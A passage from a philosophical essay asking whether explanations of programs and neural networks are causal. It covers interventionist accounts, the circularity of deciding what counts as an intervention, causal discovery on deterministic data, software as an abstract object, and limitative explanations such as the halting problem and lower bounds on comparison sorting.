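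A restricted set of inputs can hide that difference. *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* describes a model with two inputs that always have the same value, where the output uses only one of them. A description that names the wrong input as the cause still gives the right output on every permitted input, and fails only when the two inputs differ. A commenter suggests adding the condition x₁ = x₂ to the description. The reply is that this would make the predictions correct but would not make the description a good account of the mechanism.

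A defender of the triviality claim can restrict it to complete descriptions, which include every line of the program and so determine the result of every override. But people rarely offer a complete description as an explanation. "The total is wrong because the loop skipped the last row" gives one fact out of thousands. "Whenever the total is wrong, the log file is short" might be just as true, but making the log file longer would not fix the total.

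Conversely, some statements that pass the interventionist test hardly sound causal. In Icard's program about students and pencils, one variable records whether some mechanism guarantees enough pencils for everyone. He notes that this variable doesn't cause the number of spare pencils in any ordinary sense, but determines whether that number depends on the number of students. He also compares "if the vase had dropped, it would have broken" with "if the vase had been turquoise, it would have been blue". A program could represent the colours with the line blue := turquoise, so setting turquoise would change blue. But being turquoise doesn't cause a vase to be blue, since it is one way of being blue.

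Icard acknowledges that his framework blurs such distinctions. This seems to matter mainly for what the program represents. However the two colors are related in a real vase, the line copies one stored value into another, and overriding the value of turquoise changes the value of blue in the same way as for any other copy.

### Written dependences that do nothing

The remaining claim is that calling a computation "causal" adds nothing for someone who knows its code. This is the strongest version of the argument, because the code and a rule for intervening together determine the result of every intervention. But the causal facts can differ from the dependences that appear in the code.

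The line y := x × 0 computes y from x, and a correct description of the program would include this, but y is 0 whatever x is. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues define a parent much as Icard defines a direct cause. One variable is a parent of another if changing the first can change the second while everything else is held fixed, so x is not a parent of y even though it appears in the line.

The table shows three possible last lines for a program that begins a := n; b := n, where n is a whole number.

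| Last line | Setting x alone | Setting x along with other variables |
|---|---|---|
| y := x × 0 | never changes y | never changes y |
| if n × n < 0 then y := x, otherwise y := 0 | never changes y | never changes y |
| if a ≠ b then y := x, otherwise y := 0 | never changes y | changes y if a and b differ |

The programs in the last two rows each contain a branch that no ordinary run ever takes. No whole number has a negative square, so nothing can make the second program take its branch. The third program's branch goes unused only because a and b are copies of the same number. If an intervention sets a to 1 and b to 2, the program takes the branch, and y then depends on x. Under Icard's definition, x is therefore a direct cause of y in the third program but not in the second.

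A compiler that can prove that a always equals b may delete the third program's branch to save time. This preserves the output of every ordinary run but removes the arrow from x to y. So a person can know what the program outputs on each input, which is all the compiler is designed to preserve, without knowing its causal structure.

Whether x makes a difference to y depends on the values x can take, even in y := x × 0. In floating-point arithmetic, which computers use for fractions and which neural networks mostly run on, a variable can hold the value "infinity", and infinity times 0 gives a special result called "not a number". If x can be infinite, x makes a difference to y. Two people who agree on the code could disagree about whether x has a causal effect on y because they have different ranges of values in mind.

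Neural networks can have idle dependences of this kind. The Stanford AI Lab post describes a small network that adds three numbers, with three hidden units that all feed into the output. Interventions might show that changing one of these units, L2, never affects the output, so L2 plays no causal role. The simplest explanation would be a weight of 0 between L2 and the output, which means the network would compute the equivalent of x × 0. A reader can spot one zero among three weights, but can't spot contributions that cancel across thousands of units.

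Icard's proof about direct causes implies that there is also no general method for finding idle dependences. A defender of the triviality claim may correctly answer that this is a limit on what people can work out, and that the code fixes the causal facts anyway. But that doesn't make the word "causal" empty. The rules of chess fix which positions are winning for White, yet a player who knows all the rules still learns something when told that a particular position is winning. In the same way, someone who has read the whole program can still learn that x makes no difference to y.

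### When no experiment can count against the model

The interventionist reply to the triviality claim requires that causal claims can turn out false. *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, by Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, shows how easily this requirement can fail. In its example, Omar has measured two correlated quantities, A and B, and wants to know which causes which. Sofia says that A causes B, and predicts that if he sets B to 5, A will vary as before. Omar does something that makes B equal to 5, but A is now always 1. Sofia tells him that he must have intervened on A as well. He tries something else that makes B equal to 5, this time A varies as before, and Sofia takes the result as confirming her claim.

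Sofia accepts an action as an intervention on B alone only if A does not change, so her prediction that A will not change comes true whether A causes B or B causes A.

To make this general, Jørgensen and his co-authors define an interpretation as a rule for deciding which actions in the world count as which interventions in a model. A model is valid under an interpretation if the model's prediction is correct whenever an action counts as an intervention. A natural interpretation would count an action as a given intervention if the action

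- gives the chosen variables the values, or the distribution of values, that the intervention specifies,
- leaves every other variable depending on its parents in the way the model describes, and
- creates no dependence that is missing from the model's graph.

They prove that an action meets these conditions exactly when it produces the result the model predicts for that intervention. Every model that fits the undisturbed data is therefore valid, and no experiment can refute it.

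Suppose a colleague who has seen only the logs of P thinks it is Q, and so believes that b causes y. We run P on input 1 and set b to 0, but y stays at 1. Under the natural interpretation, the colleague can validly reply that we also interfered with y, because y should equal b in the colleague's model and no longer does.

A different rule might avoid the circle, but only by giving up at least one of four properties that seem reasonable.

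- If an action produces exactly what the model predicts for an intervention, it counts as that intervention.
- An action does not count as two interventions for which the model predicts different results.
- Whether an action counts as an intervention does not depend on which other interventions are under consideration.
- An action that creates a dependence missing from the graph does not count as an intervention.

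The natural interpretation has all four properties, and Jørgensen and his co-authors prove that no other rule does. Suppose a rule has all four and counts some action as the intervention d. The action creates no dependence missing from the graph, so the model must contain some intervention e, perhaps one that changes every variable, whose predicted result is what the action produced. If we add e to the interventions under consideration, the action counts as e, because it produced what the model predicts for e. It also still counts as d, because adding e does not change that. But an action cannot count as two interventions with different predictions, so the model must predict the same result for d as for e. The prediction for d was therefore correct, and the same reasoning applies to any action and any model that fits the undisturbed data.

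One way out is to count an action as setting a variable whenever it gives that variable the right value, whatever else it changes. This gives up the second property. Jørgensen et al. apply this circular rule to a simplified model of cholesterol and heart disease, in which one unit of LDL cholesterol raises a measure of heart disease by 2 and one unit of HDL lowers it by 1. Someone who records only total cholesterol finds that heart disease rises by 1/2 per unit on average, and might conclude that total cholesterol causes it. If an action raises LDL by one unit, total cholesterol rises by 1 and heart disease by 2, which refutes this total-cholesterol model. Under the circular rule it would not, because the action would also count as an intervention on heart disease. Only actions that fit the total-cholesterol model, such as raising LDL and HDL by half a unit each, would count as interventions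 on total cholesterol alone.

But the stricter rule can also reject correct models. Omar's first attempt made B equal to 5 while also fixing A at 1, so under this rule it counts as setting B. Sofia's model then fails, even if A does cause B.

Another proposal is to count only the simplest action that sets the variable, which requires a measure of simplicity. Suppose a person can walk to one of six positions, three on the left and three on the right. Positions 1, 3 and 5 carry a reward and the others a penalty, and according to a model, going left brings a reward two times in three. If the simplest way of going left is to choose at random among positions 1, 2 and 3, the model is right. If the simplest way is to take the fewest steps, the person always goes to position 2, the nearest, and gets the penalty.

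### Fixing the write operation in advance

Code seems to avoid the circularity because we can describe an intervention without mentioning its result. The instruction "After the second line runs, write 0 into b and continue" refers neither to y nor to any causal model. When y stays at 1, the colleague who thinks that P is Q can't say that we interfered with y, because we wrote only to b and didn't change the line that computes y.

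Jørgensen and his co-authors agree that artificial neural networks are an exception to their argument. At the level of activations, there seems to be no ambiguity about what counts as an intervention, since "the network is implemented to literally be a causal model". They consider the circular interpretation harmless here. Many models besides the one the engineers built satisfy it, but we have a reason, independent of any experiment, to regard the engineers' model as the causal one.

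If we set b to 0 in P and y became 0, we would suspect the debugger or the compiler rather than conclude that b causes y, because the code sets y := a. When we know the code, an intervention tests someone's claim about the program, and the code determines the right answer. The triviality claim is therefore right that an experiment on P has no causal facts to discover beyond its code and a rule for intervening. But the original experiment still showed that the colleague's claim was false.

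The escape also works only after someone has chosen a rule for intervening. Icard holds a variable fixed for the whole run, while *Temporal Causal Models as a Model of Computation* allows an intervention to hold it for only part of the run. Its example is a variable X that the program resets to 1 at every step. An intervention can keep X at 0 for any number of steps, but if it ends before the program does, X goes back to 1. Whether setting X to 0 changes its final value therefore depends on the rule. Neither rule is circular if people choose it before they see the result.

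Interventions are harder to define for variables that no line of the program mentions. *Your Causal Variables Are Irreducibly Subjective* asks what the well-defined intervention is when a researcher says that an attention head, a network component that moves information between positions in a text, causes the model to be truthful. The post compares this to the epidemiological question of whether obesity causes death, which has no clear meaning until someone says how a person's weight would change and over what period. We can overwrite the head's output precisely, but "truthful" is not the name of anything in the code, so someone has to decide what counts as a change in truthfulness.

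Jørgensen and his co-authors describe the general problem as a regress. Researchers define the actions that set a high-level variable in terms of interventions on lower-level variables, and they may need a still lower level to define those interventions. In a neural network the regress stops at the activations, but the link from activations to high-level variables can make the definition circular again. Suppose researchers look for the activations that represent a running total by trying many groups and keeping whichever group changes the output as their theory predicts. They have then chosen what counts as an intervention by whether it fits the model, much as Sofia did. They could still test the choice on inputs they had not used to make it.

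### Inferring causes from a log

People who have only a record of a program's values may be unable to tell which program produced them, even when the record is perfect. *No fuss about causality* gives seven observations of two variables, a and b, which are sometimes both 0 and sometimes different, but never both 1. The program "if a = 1 then b := 0" could have produced them, and so could "if b = 1 then a := 0". To tell these apart, the blogger proposes setting b to 1 and seeing whether a becomes 0, and setting a to 1 and seeing whether b becomes 0. The blogger regards every program as a causal model, but still relies on interventions to find out which program is running.

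Statisticians have methods for inferring causes from observation alone, but some of the best known fail on deterministic systems. Constraint-based methods look for conditional independence. Two variables are conditionally independent if, once we know the values of certain others, learning one gives no further information about the other. The PC algorithm, a standard constraint-based method, starts with a link between every pair of variables and deletes a link when it finds such an independence. It assumes faithfulness, which means that every independence in the data reflects a missing connection in the causal graph.

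*Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) shows how causal discovery goes wrong when X causes Y, Y causes Z, and Y is a deterministic function of X. Once we know X we also know Y, so learning Y tells us nothing more about Z. The algorithm therefore deletes the link between Y and Z, although Y is the direct cause of Z. It also correctly deletes the link between X and Z, because X affects Z only through Y, so Z ends up with no causes. If Y had its own noise, it would still vary among cases with the same X. That variation would affect Z, and the algorithm would keep the link between Y and Z.

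P is an extreme case because its variables x, a, b and y always equal one another. Every pair of variables is therefore independent given a third, so the algorithm can delete any link, including the real one from a to y. If it deletes links one at a time, it stops when one or two remain, and the order of the tests determines which.

Not every method fails in this way. *On Causal Discovery in the Presence of Deterministic Relations* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2024) studies score-based methods, which rate whole graphs by how well they fit the data and how simple they are. It finds that an exact search for the best score can handle deterministic relations under mild assumptions. But this search couldn't tell P from Q, because the two programs produce identical data and their graphs have three arrows each, so the graphs fit equally well and are equally simple.

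With only two variables, the problem is to find the direction of causation. Daniušis, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *Inferring deterministic causal relations*, consider a cause and an effect connected by an invertible function, so that each determines the other exactly. Without noise, independence can't reveal the direction, as with Papineau's criterion, so they assume instead that the distribution of the cause and the function that turns it into the effect arise independently.

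Suppose that X is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and causes Y = X². Squaring moves small numbers closer to 0, so the values of Y cluster there. If Y were instead the cause, with X = √Y, the function would be steepest near 0, where the values of Y are most common. That match would be a strange coincidence if the function and the distribution of the cause were independent. The method therefore averages log f′(x) over the data, where f′ is the slope of the function from the supposed cause to the supposed effect, and selects the direction in which the average is negative. For X² the average is log 2 − 1, or about −0.31, and in the opposite direction it is +0.31, so the method correctly infers that X causes Y.

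Daniušis and colleagues report strong results on real data from several fields. But for a line that only copies a value, such as a := x, the slope is 1 everywhere, so the number is 0 in both directions and the method can't determine which direction is causal. Both P and Q consist entirely of such lines. The assumption is also doubtful for a trained neural network, because training adjusts each layer's function to the data that pass through it, so the function and the distribution of its inputs are not chosen independently.

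## Whether a program, as an abstract object, can contain causes

A log of every value in P cannot show that a produces y, but anyone who reads the line y := a in the code can see that it does. That line might describe a computer, in which the contents of one memory cell affect the contents of another. Or it might describe P itself, which many computers can run at once and which would still exist if someone switched them all off. Buijsman argues that explanations of a machine learning model are about the program, not the computer, and so strictly speaking can't cite causes.

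### Software as an abstract object

Part of his argument draws on how textbooks define machine learning. An algorithm takes a set of examples, each pairing an input with the right answer, and adjusts a function f until f(input) is close to the answer for most of them. The trained model is f, or an approximation to it. Someone who asks why the model labels a photo as a cat wants to know how f treats that photo, and f is a mathematical function regardless of which machine computes it.

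The rest of the argument concerns what kind of thing a program is. In 1999 the philosopher Timothy Colburn called software a "concrete abstraction", because a program needs a language and a machine to run on, yet programmers prefer to ignore the machine. Buijsman finds it hard to see how one thing could be both abstract and concrete. He prefers later accounts on which a program is an abstract artifact. Someone creates it for a purpose, as with a chair, but no particular copy or run is the program. One of these accounts, by William Duncan, defines a program as a specification made up of instructions, which must also have a physical form that a machine can read. Giuseppe Primiero describes a series of levels, from the programmer's intention through the algorithm and the code to the machine instructions and the electrical charges they control, which, unlike algorithms, exert forces on one another.

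An interventionist might reply that this argument would also rule out ordinary causal generalizations. "Smoking causes cancer" relates two kinds of event rather than describing a particular smoker, and kinds are as abstract as programs. "In Q, b causes y" could likewise be a claim about what happens whenever a computer runs Q.

A possible answer comes from Buijsman, who says that an experiment on a running copy tells us about the model only if the code has no bugs and the hardware works properly. He gives this proviso as the reason the model has a different status from its copies. The claim that smoking causes cancer would be false if smokers got cancer no more often than other people. But the claim that b causes y in Q would still be true if a thousand faulty computers ignored b when they were meant to be running Q, and we would say that they had failed to run Q. This is a real difference,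 but it doesn't quite show that "causes" is the wrong word, since the claim about Q could mean that b causes y in every correct run.

### Causes as physical processes

In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) apply causal language directly to a neural network. Their example is a ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network that a team from MIT and Massachusetts General Hospital trained on 41,479 mammograms to sort breast tissue into four grades of density. They describe feeding a mammogram into the network and the operations of each layer as causal processes, and the signals that pass between nodes and layers as causal interactions. On their account, these processes and interactions together lead to the classification.

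The terms come from the philosopher Wesley Salmon, who defines a causal process as something that can carry a mark, or its own structure, continuously through space and time. A beam of light is a causal process, but a spot of light sweeping across a wall is not. If you hold a piece of red glass in front of the lamp, the beam is red all the way from the glass to the wall. If you hold the glass against the wall, the spot is red only while it passes the glass. A causal interaction is a meeting of processes that changes them, as when two sound waves cancel each other out. On this account, we explain an event by citing some of the processes and interactions that led to it.

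Salmon's account fits the hospital's computer well but is hard to apply to the network, because a node has no fixed place on a chip. The same circuit does the multiplications for thousands of nodes in turn, and the result for one node may move between several memories before anything uses it. An engineer could mark a pattern of charge by flipping a bit and follow the mark through the hardware, which would show that the charges form a causal process. But Buijsman already locates the causes in the hardware. To conclude that layer 3 affects layer 4, the engineer also needs to know which charges count as layer 3, and Salmon's account doesn't provide a way to determine this.

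Process accounts also leave out things that programmers call causes. If a total is wrong because a loop skipped the last row, nothing travels from the unread row to the total, just as nothing passed from the forgetful gardener to the plant. An interventionist counts skipping the row as a cause because extending the loop would correct the total.

In practice, Erasmus and colleagues do not look for causes in the chip. They note that explanations in any field end at a level its practitioners take for granted, and they would take this network's hardware for granted until something suggests that the classifications depend on it. Buijsman would recommend much the same.

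*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* describes neural networks as mathematical objects, specifically deterministic functions. Citing Salmon, it also requires explanations of them to be "ontic", meaning that they consist of real, physical entities. It says researchers should look for features, which it compares to subatomic particles because nobody sees them directly. But a feature is a pattern in a network's activations, so if the network is a function, its features are abstract too, like the slope of a curve.

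### What Buijsman keeps

Buijsman drops the word "cause" but keeps nearly all of what a causal account would say about a model. He holds that a model's output depends on its input and, with the input fixed, on its internal parameters, and that the function itself depends on the training data and procedure. In each case, if what it depends on had been different, the output or function could have been different too. He also restates Woodward's four conditions on interventions without the word "cause" and finds that changes to a model can meet all of them. A change to the input gives it a new value, cuts it off from whatever would normally have set it, and affects the output only through the function. The fourth condition, independence from other influences on the output, holds if the change doesn't also alter another part of the model.

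An abstract program meets some of these conditions more securely than a program in a debugger, because P, considered as a specification, has no stray copies of a value and no clock for a pause to disturb. Woodward's condition of statistical independence has to be reinterpreted, however, because independence is undefined for a function until someone specifies how its inputs vary.

Both sides would run the same experiments on a model and describe the results in nearly the same way, so their disagreement looks verbal. But an account without causes needs another way to explain what it means to suppose that a mathematical fact were different, and why explanations go from input to output and not from output to input.

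### Supposing that a mathematical fact were different

On input 1, the program P stores 1 in b. If P is a mathematical object, this is as necessary as 2 + 2 = 4, so "if b had been 0" supposes something impossible. Some philosophers, such as Timothy Williamson, hold that every conditional with an impossible supposition is true. It would then be true both that y would have been 1 if b had been 0 and that y would have been 0 if b had been 0. The same would hold for Q, so these conditionals would not distinguish the two programs.

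To avoid this, Buijsman uses an account from Baron, Colyvan and Ripley's *A Counterfactual Approach to Explanation in Mathematics* (2020). The account allows impossible worlds, in which some necessary truth is false, and ranks them along with possible ones by how similar they are to ours. "If A were true, B would be true" holds when some world with both A and B is closer to ours than any world with A and without B.

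An earlier paper, *How Mathematics Can Make a Difference* (Baron, Colyvan and Ripley, 2017), describes the method in three steps. You choose some facts to hold fixed, change the fact in question, and trace the consequences through everything else. The paper shows what goes wrong if you hold too much fixed. Suppose that 5 + 7 were 13, but you kept the fact that it is 12. Then 12 would equal 13, and subtracting 12 from both sides gives 0 = 1. Since m × 0 = n × 0 for any m and n, replacing 0 with 1 makes all numbers equal. Baron, Colyvan and Ripley compare this to asking what would have happened if John had worn his blue jacket instead of his green one, and concluding that blue would have been green. In both cases, the reasoning keeps a fact that the supposition was meant to replace.

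Their main example is North American cicadas, some of which emerge every 13 years and others every 17. A 14-year cicada would coincide with predators that have cycles of 1, 2, 7 or 14 years, while a 13-year cicada coincides only with those on cycles of 1 or 13. So it seems that if 13 had not been prime, the 13-year cicadas would have had a different cycle. To evaluate this claim, Baron and his co-authors replace multiplication with an operation that is the same except that 2 times 6 is 13.

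Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Counter Countermathematical Explanations*, objects that suppositions like this have no clear way of avoiding contradiction, that their consequences are sometimes impossible to trace, and that they add nothing to the explanation. Contradiction is a worry because in ordinary arithmetic 2 × 6 is 2 × 5 + 2, which is 12, so the new operation has to break the law that connects multiplication with addition. Once that law has an exception, someone has to decide which of its many consequences also fail, and the supposition about 13 doesn't settle this.

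The defenders have the better case on the other common worry, that nobody can entertain an impossibility. They point out that we can consider what would follow if the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, were true and what would follow if it were false, although one of these is impossible.

*Explanations of Mathematical Statements* (Halpern, 2025) adds impossible worlds to a definition of explanation based on causal models. Under Halpern's standard definition, a fact that an agent already knows can't be part of an explanation for that agent. Mathematical facts are true in every causal model, so the definition treats everyone as knowing all of them. But a person who sees a 200-digit number for the first time usually doesn't know whether it is prime. Halpern therefore lets the person consider possible both a world in which it is prime and one in which it isn't, although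 one of them contradicts number theory. Someone who has read a long program is in a similar position, because its code determines facts that they haven't worked out.

Claims about programs mostly don't need impossible worlds, however. Under Icard's definition, an intervention turns one program into another. "If b were set to 0, P would still output 1 on input 1" then means that a second program, identical to P except that b is held at 0, outputs 1 on input 1. This is an ordinary truth about a program that exists in whatever sense P does. Changing the input is even simpler, since f(x′) is another value of the same function. A rule for intervening specifies exactly which program to consider, whereas arithmetic has no agreed rule for changing multiplication as little as possible so that 13 has extra factors.

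### Equations that work in both directions

The question of direction is harder. *Explanatory abstractions* (2016), by Jansson and Saatsi, discusses a mother who fails to divide 23 strawberries equally among her three children, and extends Woodward's account to cover mathematical explanations of this kind. The number of strawberries explains why each child gets 7 and 2 are left over. But the equation 23 = 3 × 7 + 2 works equally well in the other direction. If each child had received 8, with 2 left over, there would have been 26 strawberries. Yet the amount each child received doesn't explain how many strawberries their mother had.

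In *Asymmetries as a Challenge to Counterfactual Accounts of Non-Causal Explanation*, Lange (2019) argues that counterfactual dependence can go both ways even when explanation goes only one way, so counterfactual accounts of non-causal explanation need some further ingredient. In a similar case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mathematical Explanation* (2008), we wouldn't have 81 stamps if we couldn't arrange them in a 9 by 9 square, but the fact that 9 × 9 = 81 doesn't explain why we have 81 stamps.

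One reply is that the dependence is not symmetrical. Fixing a model's input fixes its output, but many inputs may give the same output, so we can't infer from a different output what the input would have been. Lange answers with the example of a rock that breaks a window. If the window had not broken, most plausibly nobody would have thrown the rock, since that is a smaller change to the world than making the window bullet-proof. Once we fill in enough detail, a different effect does correspond to a particular different cause.

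Buijsman agrees with Lange, and points out that software can work backwards in this way. Given a refused loan application, for example, it can find the smallest change that would have led the model to approve it. Once someone has chosen a suitable measure of the size of a change, there is normally one answer, and so a true conditional from output to input. But the refusal does not explain the applicant's income. Buijsman expects that someone who knew exactly how a model began, how its developers trained it and how it turned out could likewise work out the training data.

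He finds the missing direction in the order of execution. The data must exist before training starts, and the input must exist before the model can process it. If we write out any repeated steps in full, a value used on the first line of a program can't depend on a value computed on the last line. Overwriting the output during a run doesn't change the input.

### The program y := x + 1

The argument that causation runs from input to output because many inputs can share one output does not work for the one-line program y := x + 1, where each value of y comes from exactly one value of x. If x had been 4, y would have been 5, and if y had been 5, x would have been 4.

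A large network's input can also be worked out from its internal activations, just as x can be worked out from y. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2026) proves that transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, turn different input texts into different activations. The proof treats activations as exact real numbers, whereas computers round them, but billions of tests on six models found no two texts with the same activations. The paper also gives an algorithm that recovers the exact text from the activations.

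Buijsman's answer gets the causal direction of the one-line program right. A computer has to read x before it can write y. If we run the program with x = 4 and then overwrite y with 9, x is still 4. But if we set x to 8 before the line runs, y becomes 9.

The program x := y − 1 matches the same pairs of numbers as y := x + 1 but has the opposite direction. As sets of pairs, the two programs are one mathematical object. They differ only as specifications: under x := y − 1 the computer reads y and writes x, and under y := x + 1 it reads x and writes y. Buijsman's two reasons for calling models abstract therefore have different consequences. If a model is a function that its training data led to, it can be reversed whenever the function is invertible, and only the specification gives an order.

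Some specifications don't give an order either. In the programming language Prolog, a programmer can state that Y is the number after X without saying which of them to compute. Given X = 4, the computer finds Y = 5, and given Y = 5, it finds X = 4. The program itself has no direction, so here the direction of each computation could come only from the run.

Execution order isn't enough to show that one variable explains another, even when combined with dependence. In P, a and b are both copies of x, so overwriting a doesn't change b. But P computes a before b, and on any input where a would have been different, b would have been different too, so a would explain b by this standard. The order is also arbitrary, since swapping the two lines would make no difference.

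Influence also doesn't always follow the order of the lines. In the program about Alf and his neighbours, B influences line 2 although the program doesn't set B until line 3. Buijsman's requirement that we write repeated steps out in full could deal with this by separating the early value of B from the late one. But this means choosing variables and a rule for intervening, which the order of execution was supposed to make unnecessary.

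The direction therefore seems to come from what each line reads and writes, together with the rule that an override replaces what a line writes and leaves what it reads unchanged. A machine has to carry out the steps in a suitable order as a result. An abstract program can have this direction too, and it does not depend on hardware. Buijsman also suggests that we could borrow the direction from the causal order of the physical runs "and be done with it." An explanation that contains no causes would then still rely on causes to distinguish it from the same equation read backwards. He accepts this for programs, but allows that other mathematical explanations, such as those that appeal to a general constraint, must get their direction from somewhere else.

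### Students and pencils

A line of code can read a variable that is not a cause of the variable it writes. Icard's program about an exam contains several relations that people would not ordinarily call causal. The variable M is 1 if some arrangement guarantees a pencil for every student and 0 if not, N is the number of students, and C is the number of spare pencils. For each i, Sᵢ is 2 if student i brought a pencil, 1 if student i did not, and 0 if there is no student i. The program runs as follows.

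1. Choose M and N at random.
2. If M = 1 then C := N, otherwise choose C at random.
3. For each i from 1 to N, choose Sᵢ at random.
4. E := 1 if C is at least the number of students who brought no pencil, otherwise 0.
5. For each i from 1 to N, Aᵢ := the larger of Sᵢ and E + 1.

The variable E records whether there are enough spare pencils, and Aᵢ whether student i is prepared, with 1 for no and 2 for yes. Suppose there are three students, only the third brought a pencil, and the random choice of C, if the program makes one, gives 1.

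| Intervention | C | E | A₁ | A₂ | A₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold M at 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Hold M at 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

By Icard's definition, M is a direct cause of C, although he thinks M only "modulates" whether C depends on N. He says something similar about N and the students' own pencils. Raising N from 3 to 4 changes S₄ from 0 to 1 or 2, so there is an arrow from N to S₄. But the number of students determines whether there is a fourth student, not whether that student forgets a pencil.

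The arrows into E and Aᵢ are odd in another way. Having three spare pencils when two students lack one is what it means to have enough pencils, not a cause of having enough. Icard also notes that he could have made N depend on all the Sᵢ, so that the program would first decide about each student and then count them. The exam would be the same, but the arrows between N and the Sᵢ would point the other way.

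A relation that includes definitions and counting is broader than causation, and "dependence" is a better name for it. This might seem to favour Buijsman, but describing the program as abstract doesn't separate the causal arrows from the rest. In the abstract program, every arrow means that one value helps to determine another. In a computer running it, every arrow corresponds to some charges that affect others. This is true of both the definition of "prepared" and the arrangement that supplies the pencils. We can learn which arrows stand for causes in the exam only from facts about the exam.

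### When the choice matters

People who study a trained model can usually say "causes" or "depends on" without changing how they do their research. The choice matters when a computer may not be doing what its program specifies.

Suppose a hospital's computer reports dense tissue for a mammogram that looks clear to a radiologist. A memory cell may have flipped during the run. In that case the flipped cell caused the report, and the learned function doesn't explain it, because the function maps that image to a different grade. Or the function may map the image to "dense", in which case an engineer could test every part of the computer without finding anything wrong. Running the same model on another computer will usually distinguish these two cases. But if both computers got their instructions from the same faulty compiler, this test won't reveal the fault, so the engineer would also have to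 compare the result with that of a different compiler.

Buijsman says that if there are no such faults, a running copy and the abstract model give the same answers. This is true when we change the input. It can be false when we change something inside, even if the compiler has done its job. Consider a small piece of a network with two lines:

- z := 3 × x
- y := (z − 1) / 2

A compiler can replace these lines with the single line y := 1.5 × x − 0.5, which gives the same y for every x. Engineers routinely do the same with networks like ResNet-18, merging each layer's main calculation with the rescaling step that follows, because the merged version is faster. Setting z to 5 in the original lines makes y equal to 2, but the single line has no z to set. A researcher who reports that z affects the output is right about the specification the developers wrote but wrong about the computer in the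 hospital, where no electrical charge ever represented z.

If the model is a function, the two versions are the same model, and we can't say whether z affects y until we pick a version. If the model is a specification, they are two models that compute the same function. Buijsman's argument uses both descriptions, and either is enough for questions about inputs and outputs. For questions about the steps in between, a researcher needs the specification or a particular machine, and has to say which one they are using.

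Training raises a different difficulty for the abstract view. Buijsman describes face recognition systems that were much less accurate for people with darker skin because the training photographs were mostly of people with light skin. Developers added more varied photographs, and the gap became much smaller. He treats this dependence, too, as not strictly causal. But people collected the photographs, and the result was a new file of numbers on a disk, which seems as causal as anything in engineering. A mathematical function can't improve, so on the abstract view the developers switched to a different function, and their photographs changed which function people's computers were running.

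## Explanations of programs that cite no causes

Buijsman would remove the word "cause" from every explanation of a program. On a more modest view, programs may well contain causes, but some good explanations of what programs do, or fail to do, don't mention them. Curtis-Trudel (2023), in *Mathematical Explanation in Computer Science*, discusses what he calls limitative explanations, which explain why no program can solve a certain problem, or solve it within a given amount of time or memory. He borrows a textbook story about an employee who spends weeks looking for a fast algorithm and would like to tell the boss that he failed "because no such algorithm is possible". Curtis-Trudel takes this "because" at face value, and mostly assumes that such results are explanatory.

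### The halting problem

Some programs stop and others run forever, often because of a bug. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will stop.

Suppose that someone has written such a program, H. Given the text of any program p and an input i, H always stops, and answers "yes" if p stops on i and "no" if it doesn't. We can then write a program D, which takes the text of a program p:

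1. run H on p, with the text of p as the input
2. if the answer is "yes", loop forever; otherwise stop

When D runs on its own text, it either stops or runs forever. If it stops, H must have output "no", which means that D doesn't stop. If it runs forever, H must have output "yes", which means that D stops. H's output is wrong in both cases, so H can't exist.

Turing's proof applies to any program H that someone proposes as a solution to the halting problem. A particular mistake may have a causal explanation. For example, H may give a wrong answer because it stops checking after a million steps, and raising the limit to two million may correct that answer. But an intervention on H only produces another program, and the proof covers that one too. No intervention on any variable in H changes the fact that H fails on some program, so this fact has no difference-maker inside H.

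Curtis-Trudel gives a similar example about compilers. For any program that runs forever without producing output, the shortest equivalent program is a single instruction that jumps back to itself. A compiler that always found the shortest equivalent program would therefore reveal which programs never stop. No program can do this for every program, so no such compiler exists.

Curtis-Trudel also raises a difficulty for his own view, which is that real computers have finite memory. A computer with n bits of memory, including those in its processor, has at most 2ⁿ possible states. A deterministic computer that returns to an earlier state will repeat itself forever, so a larger computer could decide whether it halts by running a copy and watching for a repeated state. Taken literally, the theorem therefore doesn't apply to a laptop. He replies that the amount of memory is a contingent fact,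 and that ignoring it reveals what the computer's basic operations can and can't do. This seems right about the operations. But a laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory has about 2 to the power of 69 billion possible states, and that number explains better than the theorem does why nobody can check its programs by waiting for a repeat.

### Sorting eight items

Limits on sorting hold even for programs with finite memory. Some programs sort a list and learn about its order only by comparing two items at a time. Eight different items can arrive in 8! = 40,320 orders. Each comparison has two possible results, so k comparisons can give at most 2ᵏ different sequences of results. If two orders give the same sequence, a deterministic program moves the items in the same way for both, and the same moves can't sort both. The program therefore needs a different sequence for each order. Fifteen comparisons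 give at most 32,768 sequences, which is too few, so every program of this kind needs at least 16 comparisons for some order of eight items.

By the same argument, 2ᵏ must be at least n! for n items, so k must be at least log₂(n!). This is roughly n log₂ n − 1.44n, or about 18.5 million comparisons for a million items. Actual methods come close to this limit. Merge sort, which repeatedly combines short sorted lists into longer ones, never needs more than 17 comparisons for eight items, whereas comparing every pair takes 28.

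The argument assumes that the program is deterministic, and determinism is supposed to make every correct account of a program causal. But the argument doesn't trace how any value in a run affects another.

### Explanation by constraint

Curtis-Trudel argues that neither of the two usual causal accounts of computational explanation covers such cases. On the mechanistic account, which Piccinini defends, we explain what a computer does by describing its parts, what each part does and how they work together. But the sorting argument applies to programs with very different parts and organisation, as long as they rely on comparisons. On the interventionist account, we look for factors that make a difference to the outcome. But holding a variable in a sorting program fixed gives another program that relies on comparisons, so the same limit applies.

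He turns instead to Lange's account of explanation by constraint, in which we explain a fact by showing that it is more necessary than any causal law could make it. The standard example is Königsberg, where seven bridges connected four areas of land and nobody managed to walk across every bridge exactly once. A walker who enters an area by one bridge has to leave by another, except at the start and end of the walk, so at most two areas can have an odd number of bridges, but in Königsberg all four did. Different laws of physics would not have made the walk possible, and they would not let a laptop solve the halting problem.

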